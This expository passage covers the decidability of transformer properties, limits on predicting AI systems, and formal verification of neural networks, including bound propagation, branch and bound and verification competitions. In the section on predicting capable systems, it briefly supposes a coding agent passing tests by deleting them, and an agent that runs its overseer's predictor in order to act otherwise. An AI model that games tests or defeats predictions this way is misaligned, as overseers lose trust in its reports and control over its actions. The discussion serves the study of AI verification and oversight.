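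Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that for a class of encoders, no algorithm can always decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text, if the arithmetic is exact and texts can have any length. Encoders are transformers that take in a whole text at once. The proof uses puzzles in which neighbouring tiles must match. Such a puzzle can represent a program's run, with each row of tiles showing the program's memory at one moment and the matching rules allowing only correct next steps. For every set of tiles, they constructed a transformer that accepts a text if and only if the text lists a complete and correct tiling, row by row. Its attention heads compare each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the following row. The transformer only checks a transcript of the run, but a transcript that passes exists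 if and only if the program halts.

The transformer needs the exact position of every tile to find the right neighbours, and positions in longer texts need more digits. Sälzer and colleagues showed that whether the transformer accepts any text is still undecidable if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, as on a real chip, the question becomes decidable. The network can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any very long text it accepts contains stretches that could be cut without changing the result. If it accepts any text, it therefore accepts one below a length that can be calculated from the network's size, and a program can try every text below that length.

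| Precision of the arithmetic | Length of the text | Can a program always tell whether the transformer accepts any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, or growing with the text | Unlimited | No |
| Any | Limited | Yes, by trying every text |
| Fixed | Unlimited | Yes, but the worst cases take exponential time or more |

State space models are the main rival design for processing text. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports that the same two limits, on length and precision, restore decidability for them.

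The 2024 proof relied on hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax, which spreads attention over all positions, and it was unclear whether the result would carry over. It does, as Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, one could accept a text exactly if it contains each of the letters a, b and c at least once and the counts satisfy

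a³ + b³ = c³.

This transformer accepts no input, but proving that requires proving a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. No method can determine in general which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, so none can determine in general which of these transformers accept at least one input.

Two networks may agree on every short text and differ on a longer one. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can calculate, from the networks' size, how long the tested texts must be for agreement on all of them to guarantee agreement on every text. This holds even for transformers with two layers, if the precision inside attention grows with the text. At fixed precision, a length exponential in the networks' size is enough, and in the worst case it is necessary. Failures on longer inputs also occur in practice. The paper cites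 an experiment in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion.

Fixed precision makes the questions decidable, but they can still be hard to answer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) constructs small hard-attention transformers whose shortest accepted text is extremely long. One example works as a counter, accepting a text only if it lists the 16 binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a separator after each. At every separator, the network looks back to the previous number and checks that the new one is exactly 1 larger. Arranging such counters in rows and columns gives transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 9 that is about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the number of atoms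 in the observable universe.

Nobody could find such a text by testing. On standard assumptions, any method that settles every case of this kind needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The result is less worrying for a deployed model, because a text too long for the context window can't trigger anything. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot contain such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

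All of these are worst-case results, and the worst cases are networks that logicians built by hand. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, worked with C-RASP, a small programming language that closely matches what transformers can learn. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts any input. But when they translated particular programs into a form existing verification tools accept, finding and verifying each program took at most 300 seconds in total. The programs do simple things such as recognising balanced brackets, and a search algorithm found them from examples, so they are very different from a language model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, describes relating such results to real trained models as a central challenge.

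### Computations without shortcuts

Even if a question about a program is decidable, there may be no faster way to answer it than running the program. Turing wrote in 1950, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He attributed this largely to not doing enough calculation beforehand, but for some programs, predicting the result may take as much calculation as the program itself does.

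The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less work than the process itself takes. His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells, in which the colour of each cell depends on the three cells above it. The pattern starts from a single black cell. In Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. The resulting pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, and a short calculation with binary digits gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row. In Rule 30, which is almost as simple, a cell is black if either the upper-left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two is, but not both. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30 by 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the cells of its central column takes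 as much work as it seems to.

Nobody had proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, but some computations are provably close to irreducible. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that faster programs cannot. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps for an input of length n, but not in n² steps. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program D takes the text of a program P, runs P on that text for a set number of steps, and gives the opposite yes-or-no answer if P finishes in time. A much faster program can't match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text.

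The theorem does not show that any given trained network is like D, which is constructed only to contradict faster programs. It also concerns how the amount of computation grows as inputs get longer without limit, but a network with a fixed input window has finitely many possible inputs.

Predicting a network can, however, be as hard as the task it performs. If a model correctly writes out the first thousand rows of Rule 30, anyone who predicts its reply exactly has worked out those rows too, so a shortcut for predicting the model would also be a shortcut for Rule 30. Much ordinary text is easier to predict. In 2023 Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google had a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check the guesses in one pass. They got the same outputs two to three times faster, which was possible only because the small model guessed many of the large model's tokens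 correctly with a fraction of the computation.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Even unlimited computing power cannot guarantee a correct prediction if the system learns of the prediction and reacts to it. Suppose a lamp is programmed to stay off if someone tells it "you will be on" and to turn on if someone tells it "you will be off". The lamp is deterministic, yet nobody can truthfully tell it what it will do. More generally, let a(p) be what a system does after it receives the prediction p. The prediction comes true only if a(p) = p, and no p satisfies this equation for the lamp. A language model can behave the same way if its prompt contains a prediction of its answer and an instruction to give the opposite one.

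Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future, even in a world of classical physics. Donald MacKay pointed out in 1960 that if a scientist predicted a person's choice from the state of their brain, believing the prediction would change that state. A prediction that was correct while it stayed secret therefore need not be correct for the person who hears it. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers concluded in 2010 that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe. A predictor inside the universe interacts with what it predicts, and some systems will respond by doing the opposite of what was predicted.

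The argument shows that no method can always give a true prediction to a system that can react to it. Someone could still predict what the lamp will do and keep the prediction in a sealed envelope. They could also state correctly what the lamp will do after each possible announcement. An operator learns the same kind of thing about a model by running a copy of it on both versions of the prompt.

A public prediction can come true even if people react to it, as long as their reaction varies smoothly with the prediction. Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and the candidate then gets 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

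Keeping a prediction secret from an agent may not be enough to make it reliable. If the agent has a copy of the predictor's program and inputs, and enough time to run it, the agent can work out the prediction and then do something else. D makes H's prediction wrong in this way in Turing's proof. An operator who wants to rely on such a prediction therefore has to keep the agent from running the predictor before acting.

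### Predicting a more capable system

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI control, argued in 2020 that people cannot accurately predict all the actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. He also argues by contradiction. If a less intelligent observer could predict every decision the system makes, the observer could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. For example, anyone who could always predict a champion chess program's moves could play as well as the program.

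This argument applies to a person who has to predict the moves unaided. A beginner who runs a second copy of the program can predict every move while remaining a beginner, provided the copy reproduces the original exactly. The argument is also about predicting all of a system's actions, and some of them are easy to predict. When a player has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can name it.

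People can also predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A spectator who barely knows the rules can use this formula, and the spectator's confidence in the result grows with the program's strength, although its moves become harder to guess.

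Such a forecast depends on knowing the system's goal, and it predicts only that the system will reach that goal, not how. In chess this is usually enough, because a program can affect only the position on the board. An agent working on a company's computers has many more ways to reach its goal. Someone may be able to predict with great confidence that a coding agent will make all the tests pass, but not whether it will do so by fixing the program or by deleting the tests.

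## How a verifier proves a property for every input

A forecast that a strong chess program will win depends on a guess about the program's goal. A verifier makes no such guess. It starts from the network's weights and tries to prove that every input in some set X leads to an output with a stated property. If N is the network and ψ is the property, the question is whether

for every x in X, ψ(N(x)) is true.

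A verifier can sometimes determine whether a property holds for every input in a set, even an infinite one, because it calculates with whole sets of inputs at once. A person can do the same calculations by hand for a small enough network.

### The property and its counterexamples

The example here is a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computes

a = x₁ + x₂

b = x₁ − x₂

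f = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same first layer in its worked examples. The property to prove is that f is at most 2.5 for every allowed input.

The property is false exactly when some allowed input makes f greater than 2.5. Such an input is called a counterexample, and most tools try to determine whether one exists. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a tool returns "unsatisfiable" when it has shown that no counterexample exists, which proves the property, and "satisfiable" when it has found one.

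Verifiers often look for a counterexample first because the search usually takes little compute. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the property. If a step leaves the allowed set, the method moves the input back to the edge. Starting from x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and f is 0.4. Raising x₁ increases both a and b, while changing x₂ increases one as much as it decreases the other, so the search raises x₁ to its limit of 1, where f = 1.1 + 0.9 = 2. This would refute the claim that f is at most 1.5, but it doesn't show whether f can exceed 2.5.

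The same search makes no progress from x₁ = −0.9 and x₂ = 0, because both ReLUs output zero there and small changes to the input keep them at zero. Tools therefore start from many points, but even a thorough search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the property holds for every input.

### Intervals

The simplest form of bound propagation works with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. Suppose a layer computes Ax + c before its ReLUs, and each input lies between a lower limit in the list l and an upper limit in the list u. Let A⁺ be the table A with zeros in place of its negative weights, and A⁻ the same table with zeros in place of its positive ones. Then the layer's results lie between

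A⁺l + A⁻u + c and A⁺u + A⁻l + c.

To find the lower limit, the verifier multiplies positive weights by the smallest inputs and negative weights by the largest, then adds the products. For the upper limit, it swaps the smallest and largest inputs. In the example, the weights for b are 1 and −1, so its upper limit is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 and its lower limit is −2. The limits for a are also −2 and 2. A ReLU turns the range from −2 to 2 into the range from 0 to 2, so f lies between 0 and 4.

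An upper bound of 4 neither proves nor refutes that f is at most 2.5, because f may never get near 4. In this case it cannot, since a can be 2 only when both inputs are 1, and b can be 2 only when x₂ is −1. The interval method does not capture this conflict because it keeps a separate range for each unit.

This loss grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a more precise method with a version that used intervals inside parts of the network. In networks with 256 units per layer, the bounds moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide are rarely useful.

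### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced one called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the incoming sum z lies between l and u, there are three possibilities:

- If l is at least 0, the ReLU gives z, and no approximation is necessary.
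- If u is at most 0, the ReLU gives 0, again exactly.
- If l is negative and u is positive, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. For both a and b, l is −2 and u is 2, so

ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1.

Adding these gives

f ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound has improved from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels out, which it could not do when a and b were only ranges.

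In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with a line, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses the line below any ReLU that has a negative weight, because subtracting too little overestimates the output. The lines depend on l and u for each unit, which the verifier can find by running the same calculation backwards from that unit.

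The result is a linear formula in the inputs, such as x₁ + 2. The verifier can find its maximum without a search by setting each input to its upper limit if that input's coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. According to Zhang and colleagues, the running time for a network with m layers of n units grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width makes it about eight times as long.

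The same approach works for any operation that fits between two linear functions. For tanh and sigmoid, CROWN uses tangents and lines between two points of the curve. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier built on CROWN, also give bounds for multiplication. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, for example, then

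−x − y − 1 ≤ xy ≤ −x + y + 1.

For x = −1 and y = 1, the upper limit is 3, but the product is −1. Attention heads multiply activations together, so a verifier has to deal with gaps like this throughout a transformer.

### Optimised slopes

The slope α of the lower line is free, and the choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. The upper bound on f doesn't depend on it, because both ReLUs have positive weights. But suppose someone also wants to prove that f is at least −0.5. With slope α for a and slope α′ for b,

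f ≥ αa + α′b = (α + α′)x₁ + (α − α′)x₂.

The lowest value of this formula over the allowed inputs is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. CROWN sets a slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here u and |l| are equal, so both slopes are 1. The lower bound is then −2, and the proof fails.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradients to improve the slopes, much as training improves weights, in a method called α-CROWN. In the example, it would reduce both slopes towards 0, where the lower bound equals the true minimum of 0, which f reaches at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time and still have proved the bound it has reached.

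However, no choice of lines can bring the upper bound on f below 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a and b are both 1. Any straight line that is at least 0 at −2 and at least 2 at 2 must be at least 1.5 at 1, so two such lines add up to at least 3 there, although f is only 2. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that plain CROWN bounds cannot improve with more running time and compares several verifiers that avoid this limit by enclosing groups of ReLUs together instead of one at a time.

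### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. It calculates a bound for each case and splits any case whose bound is still too high again. In the example, it can start by splitting on the sign of a.

If a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0, so f = ReLU(b). Since b is at most 2, f is at most 2 whatever the sign of b, which finishes this case.

If a is not negative, ReLU(a) is exactly a, but b can still have either sign. The verifier therefore keeps the upper line for b:

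f ≤ a + b/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

This is no better than before, so the verifier divides this case by the sign of b:

- If b is not negative, f = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If b is negative, f = a = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The three cases cover every allowed input, so f never exceeds 2, which proves the property. The counterexample search had already found an input where f is 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

Two ReLUs could have required four cases, but the verifier needed only three because a simple bound settled the case where a is negative without a further split. Each additional ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign can split every remaining case in two, so ten such ReLUs can give 1,024 cases, and 50 can give about 10¹⁵. Some combinations of signs may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one layer, for example, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line across the square of inputs,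 and 50 lines divide a square into at most 1,276 regions. But this limit rises quickly with the number of inputs, and if every ReLU has its own input, all 2⁵⁰ combinations can occur.

Verifiers therefore try to leave as few signs uncertain as possible. A smaller set of inputs gives narrower ranges, so more ReLUs are definitely on or off. This is one reason local robustness, which concerns only small changes to one input, is easier to prove than properties of all inputs. Graphics processors also help, since they can calculate bounds for tens of thousands of cases at once.

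A verifier can also divide the inputs instead of the ReLUs. One rule that Li and colleagues describe is to halve the input for which the width of its range times the size of its coefficient in the current bound is largest. The bound x₁ + 2 depends only on x₁, so the rule halves the range of x₁. The lower half immediately gives a bound of 1.33, but the upper half gives 2.67, so the verifier halves it again. With x₂ still anywhere between −1 and 1, the result is:

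| Range of x₁ | Range of both a and b | Linear bound on f | Its highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | (2x₁ + 4)/3 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 0.6(2x₁ + 2) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.8(2x₁ + 1) | 2.4 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so this proof is also complete. Halving inputs works well when there are few of them, but it can fail when a property has no margin. If the property were that f is at most 2, halving would never finish. b can have either sign in any box around the corner where both inputs are 1, however small the box, and the linear bound stays slightly above 2. Splitting by the signs of a and b proves that f is at most 2 using three cases.

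When a verifier divides by the sign of a ReLU, it gains a fact that it can use to improve the bounds. Suppose it needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the case where a is at most 0. Over the whole square of inputs, the bound is 3. But if a is at most 0, then −βa is at least 0 for any positive number β, so adding it can only raise the total:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁, which is at most 1. This is the best possible bound, because 2x₁ + x₂ equals 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. *Beta-CROWN* builds such multipliers into bound propagation, so a verifier doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes α and the multipliers β.

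Some other verifiers translate the network into equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe an exact translation that adds a switch δ, equal to 0 or 1, for each ReLU of uncertain sign. If z stands for ReLU(a), the conditions are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ 2δ, z ≤ a + 2(1 − δ).

The constraints force z to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal a when δ = 1. The solver then looks for an allowed input that breaks the property. It still has to choose 0 or 1 for each δ, so the number of combinations can double with each ReLU here too.

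### Proved, refuted or unknown

Interval and linear bounds are sound because no step can make the computed range of outputs too narrow. They are incomplete because the range may be too wide to settle whether a property holds. Given the bound of 3, a verifier must return "unknown" for the property that f is at most 2.5, although the property is true. Splitting the problem into cases by the sign of each ReLU's input can make the method complete for ReLU networks. There are finitely many combinations of signs, and in each case the network is a linear formula, so a standard algorithm can find its exact maximum.

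Even a complete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", because it has a time limit. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample first, then tries a single round of linear bounds, and starts branch and bound only if neither settles the question. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, stops before branch and bound and returns "unknown" for every question still unsettled.

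Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports scoring rules that reflect the danger of false answers. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. One entrant, SobolBox, tests well-chosen sample inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they may usually be right but are not proofs.

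### Rounding

The calculations so far used exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network run on computers that round. If the true upper bound is slightly above 2.5 and the verifier's computer rounds it down to 2.5, the verifier will report a false proof. To prevent this, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its range always contains the exact answer. Jia and Rinard (2020) reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that most verifiers that relied on approximate bounds did not do this. They also found images that a network misclassified when it ran, although a verifier that used a general-purpose solver had reported that no such images existed.

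Even with careful rounding, a verifier guarantees only a range that contains the exact answer. The running network's answer also depends on the order in which it adds, so it can fall outside that range. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. A verifier that subtracts the two large numbers first gets a range that contains only 1, but a network that adds from left to right in FP32 gets 0.

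Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks they designed to be sensitive to such differences, and every verifier missed some behaviour that could occur in use. This result doesn't show that ordinary networks often break their proved properties. In the worked example, the true maximum is 2 and rounding in FP32 changes the result by less than a millionth, so the bound of 2.5 is safe. The risk is greater for large networks, where many rounding errors can add up, and for properties that hold only by a small margin.

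A verifier can also cover the rounded network if it calculates its bounds with the same order of additions, precision and rounding rules as the running software. The order must be fixed and known, so kernels that always add in the same order, which engineers developed to make replies reproducible, would also help with proofs. However, a proof for one type of chip might not hold on another. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks instead, whose arithmetic avoids floating point. Some tools already allow for rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French verifier whose developers say that its bounds remain sound in floating point. In 2026 the developers specified that this applies when PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor.

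Rounding affects refutations too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the problem's rules, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. For example, if the property is that f is at most 2, one tool can prove it while another offers x₁ = 1.0001, slightly above its limit, where f is 2.0002. In 2026 the organisers required every input to meet its limits exactly and ran the network themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that offered the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a tool that had proved the property.

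### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and even one that uses a sound method can have bugs. Competitions normally detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so they can miss an error if no tool finds one. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set about vision transformers (transformers that process images). No entrant found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

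Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on properties known to be false. They chose inputs in advance and trained small networks to misclassify them while resisting strong searches for counterexamples. This produced 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why searches missed them. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

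Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the 206 false properties must have a bug, and three verifiers reported such proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, gave false proofs for some networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both used the same library, which calculated bounds as if the distance between neighbouring patches always equalled their width. When it didn't, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

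A verifier can pass all these tests and still have bugs they don't trigger. Other methods check the proof itself. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every result lies within the bounds it has calculated. In the worked example, a single run with a = 2.1 would show that the range from −2 to 2 was wrong. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues presented a verifier that writes out a proof of each answer for a separate program to check. Their method works with only one verifier, and users of most others still have to trust the code.

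## What has been proved so far and what it costs

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that could handle ReLU networks about ten times larger than earlier exact methods. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex at first allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when a ReLU needs repeated correction.

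Katz and colleagues tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Kaulen and colleagues describe these networks, which are still a standard test for verifiers. The 45 networks each have 300 units in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties checked is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

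Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each result concerns a single piece of advice, so none shows that two aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both move afterwards.

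### Worst cases and typical cases

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and running the network once is enough to check one. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

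The proof, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, turns a puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause is true exactly when

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = 0.

A network can add up one such term per clause, and the total is zero only if every clause is true. But a network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every input to 0.5 would make all the terms zero. The network therefore has another output, which adds up

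ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for every variable x. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. Both outputs can be zero together only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. If NP also differs from the related class co-NP, some true properties have no short proof. Both questions are open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how much arithmetic it takes to calculate certain polynomials. According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade commented that P versus NP still needs new methods.

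NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and the networks people train may be much easier to verify. Even some networks built from puzzles are easy. The 2025 competition included 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, translated into networks. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible solutions, yet three verifiers settled all 100 puzzles. Ordinary puzzle-solving programs also solve random puzzles of this size easily, so the result is only weak evidence about hard ones. PyRAT, a verifier that relies on different kinds of bounds, solved all 50 puzzles that had a solution but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

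### The 2025 competition

The organisers of the yearly competition run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Each question has its own time limit, from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to several minutes for some image networks, and the limits for one benchmark normally total at most six hours. In 2025 they ranked seven verifiers on 16 main benchmarks, and nine more formed a separate track.

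α,β-CROWN won. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. One benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 of the questions, and without it the share was 92%. These shares do not carry over to an arbitrary network, because people design the benchmarks with the verifiers in mind. For example, the team behind a benchmark of networks for computer systems, such as database indexes, replaced a tree of several networks with a single one because verifiers could not easily handle the tree.

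The networks in the benchmarks ranged from 275 parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training) to 138 million. The table includes some benchmarks from the separate track.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 (68 proved, 12 refuted) |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
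| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 (all proved) |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 (100 proved, 29 refuted) |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 (9 proved, 12 refuted) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 (17 proved, 1 refuted) |

A high score can also come from wrong answers. On the classifiers for 100 kinds of object, the verifier NNV reported proofs of 190 out of 200 properties, which put it first under one of the two scoring rules. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. Under the other rule, which allowed for small rounding differences, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. These answers may have come from NNV's mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

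### Why the number of parameters misleads

α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16 but failed on 75 of the 200 about the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The questions were very different. Some of those about VGG-16 allowed a single pixel to change, others several pixels, and others the whole image.

Changing a single pixel has little effect on most of the network. In the first layer of VGG-16, each unit receives a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and 64 units share each patch. One pixel can therefore affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The others keep the same value, so the verifier can treat them as constants. The change spreads to more units in later layers, but if it stays small, few ReLUs can switch on or off, so the weights add arithmetic but not many cases for the verifier to check.

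For the vision transformers, all 3,072 numbers in an image could change at the same time by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels and too small for anyone to notice. But together these changes can affect every unit, which loosens the bounds, and the attention heads loosen them further by multiplying uncertain numbers by each other. The transformers are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

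The benchmark's designers removed the images for which a search found a counterexample and those for which a simple method found a proof. With 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. Because of the filtering, 125 out of 200 is not the share of all images on which the networks are provably robust.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs have an uncertain sign. For example, suppose z always lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) is simply z, and a verifier has nothing to approximate. But z also equals

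2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs can be on or off. On a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 questions, although the networks had at most 625,000 parameters and the rewritten ones had three times the usual time limit.

The range of inputs a property covers also matters. One benchmark tests whether a robot that recognises objects indoors gives the same answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

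### The July 2026 competition

In July 2026 the competition grew to 13 verifiers and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The time limits add up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per question. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, followed by the newcomer Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines most of the known methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It came second, which suggests that AI can now do much of the programming that used to take a research group years.

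More teams are also attempting the difficult networks. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. VGG-16, the vision transformers and the 275-parameter drone controller got too few votes in 2025 but enough in 2026.

The organisers also introduced a new specification language. The old one could not express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network, as many useful properties do. For example, to prove that a network's output never falls when an input rises, a verifier must compare the outputs for two different inputs. The 2026 competition had 50 questions of this type about the ACAS Xu networks.

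### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Larger networks also need more memory. α,β-CROWN normally keeps all the weights and the coefficient tables for its linear bounds on one GPU. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that engineers use to train large models and tested them with two GPUs.

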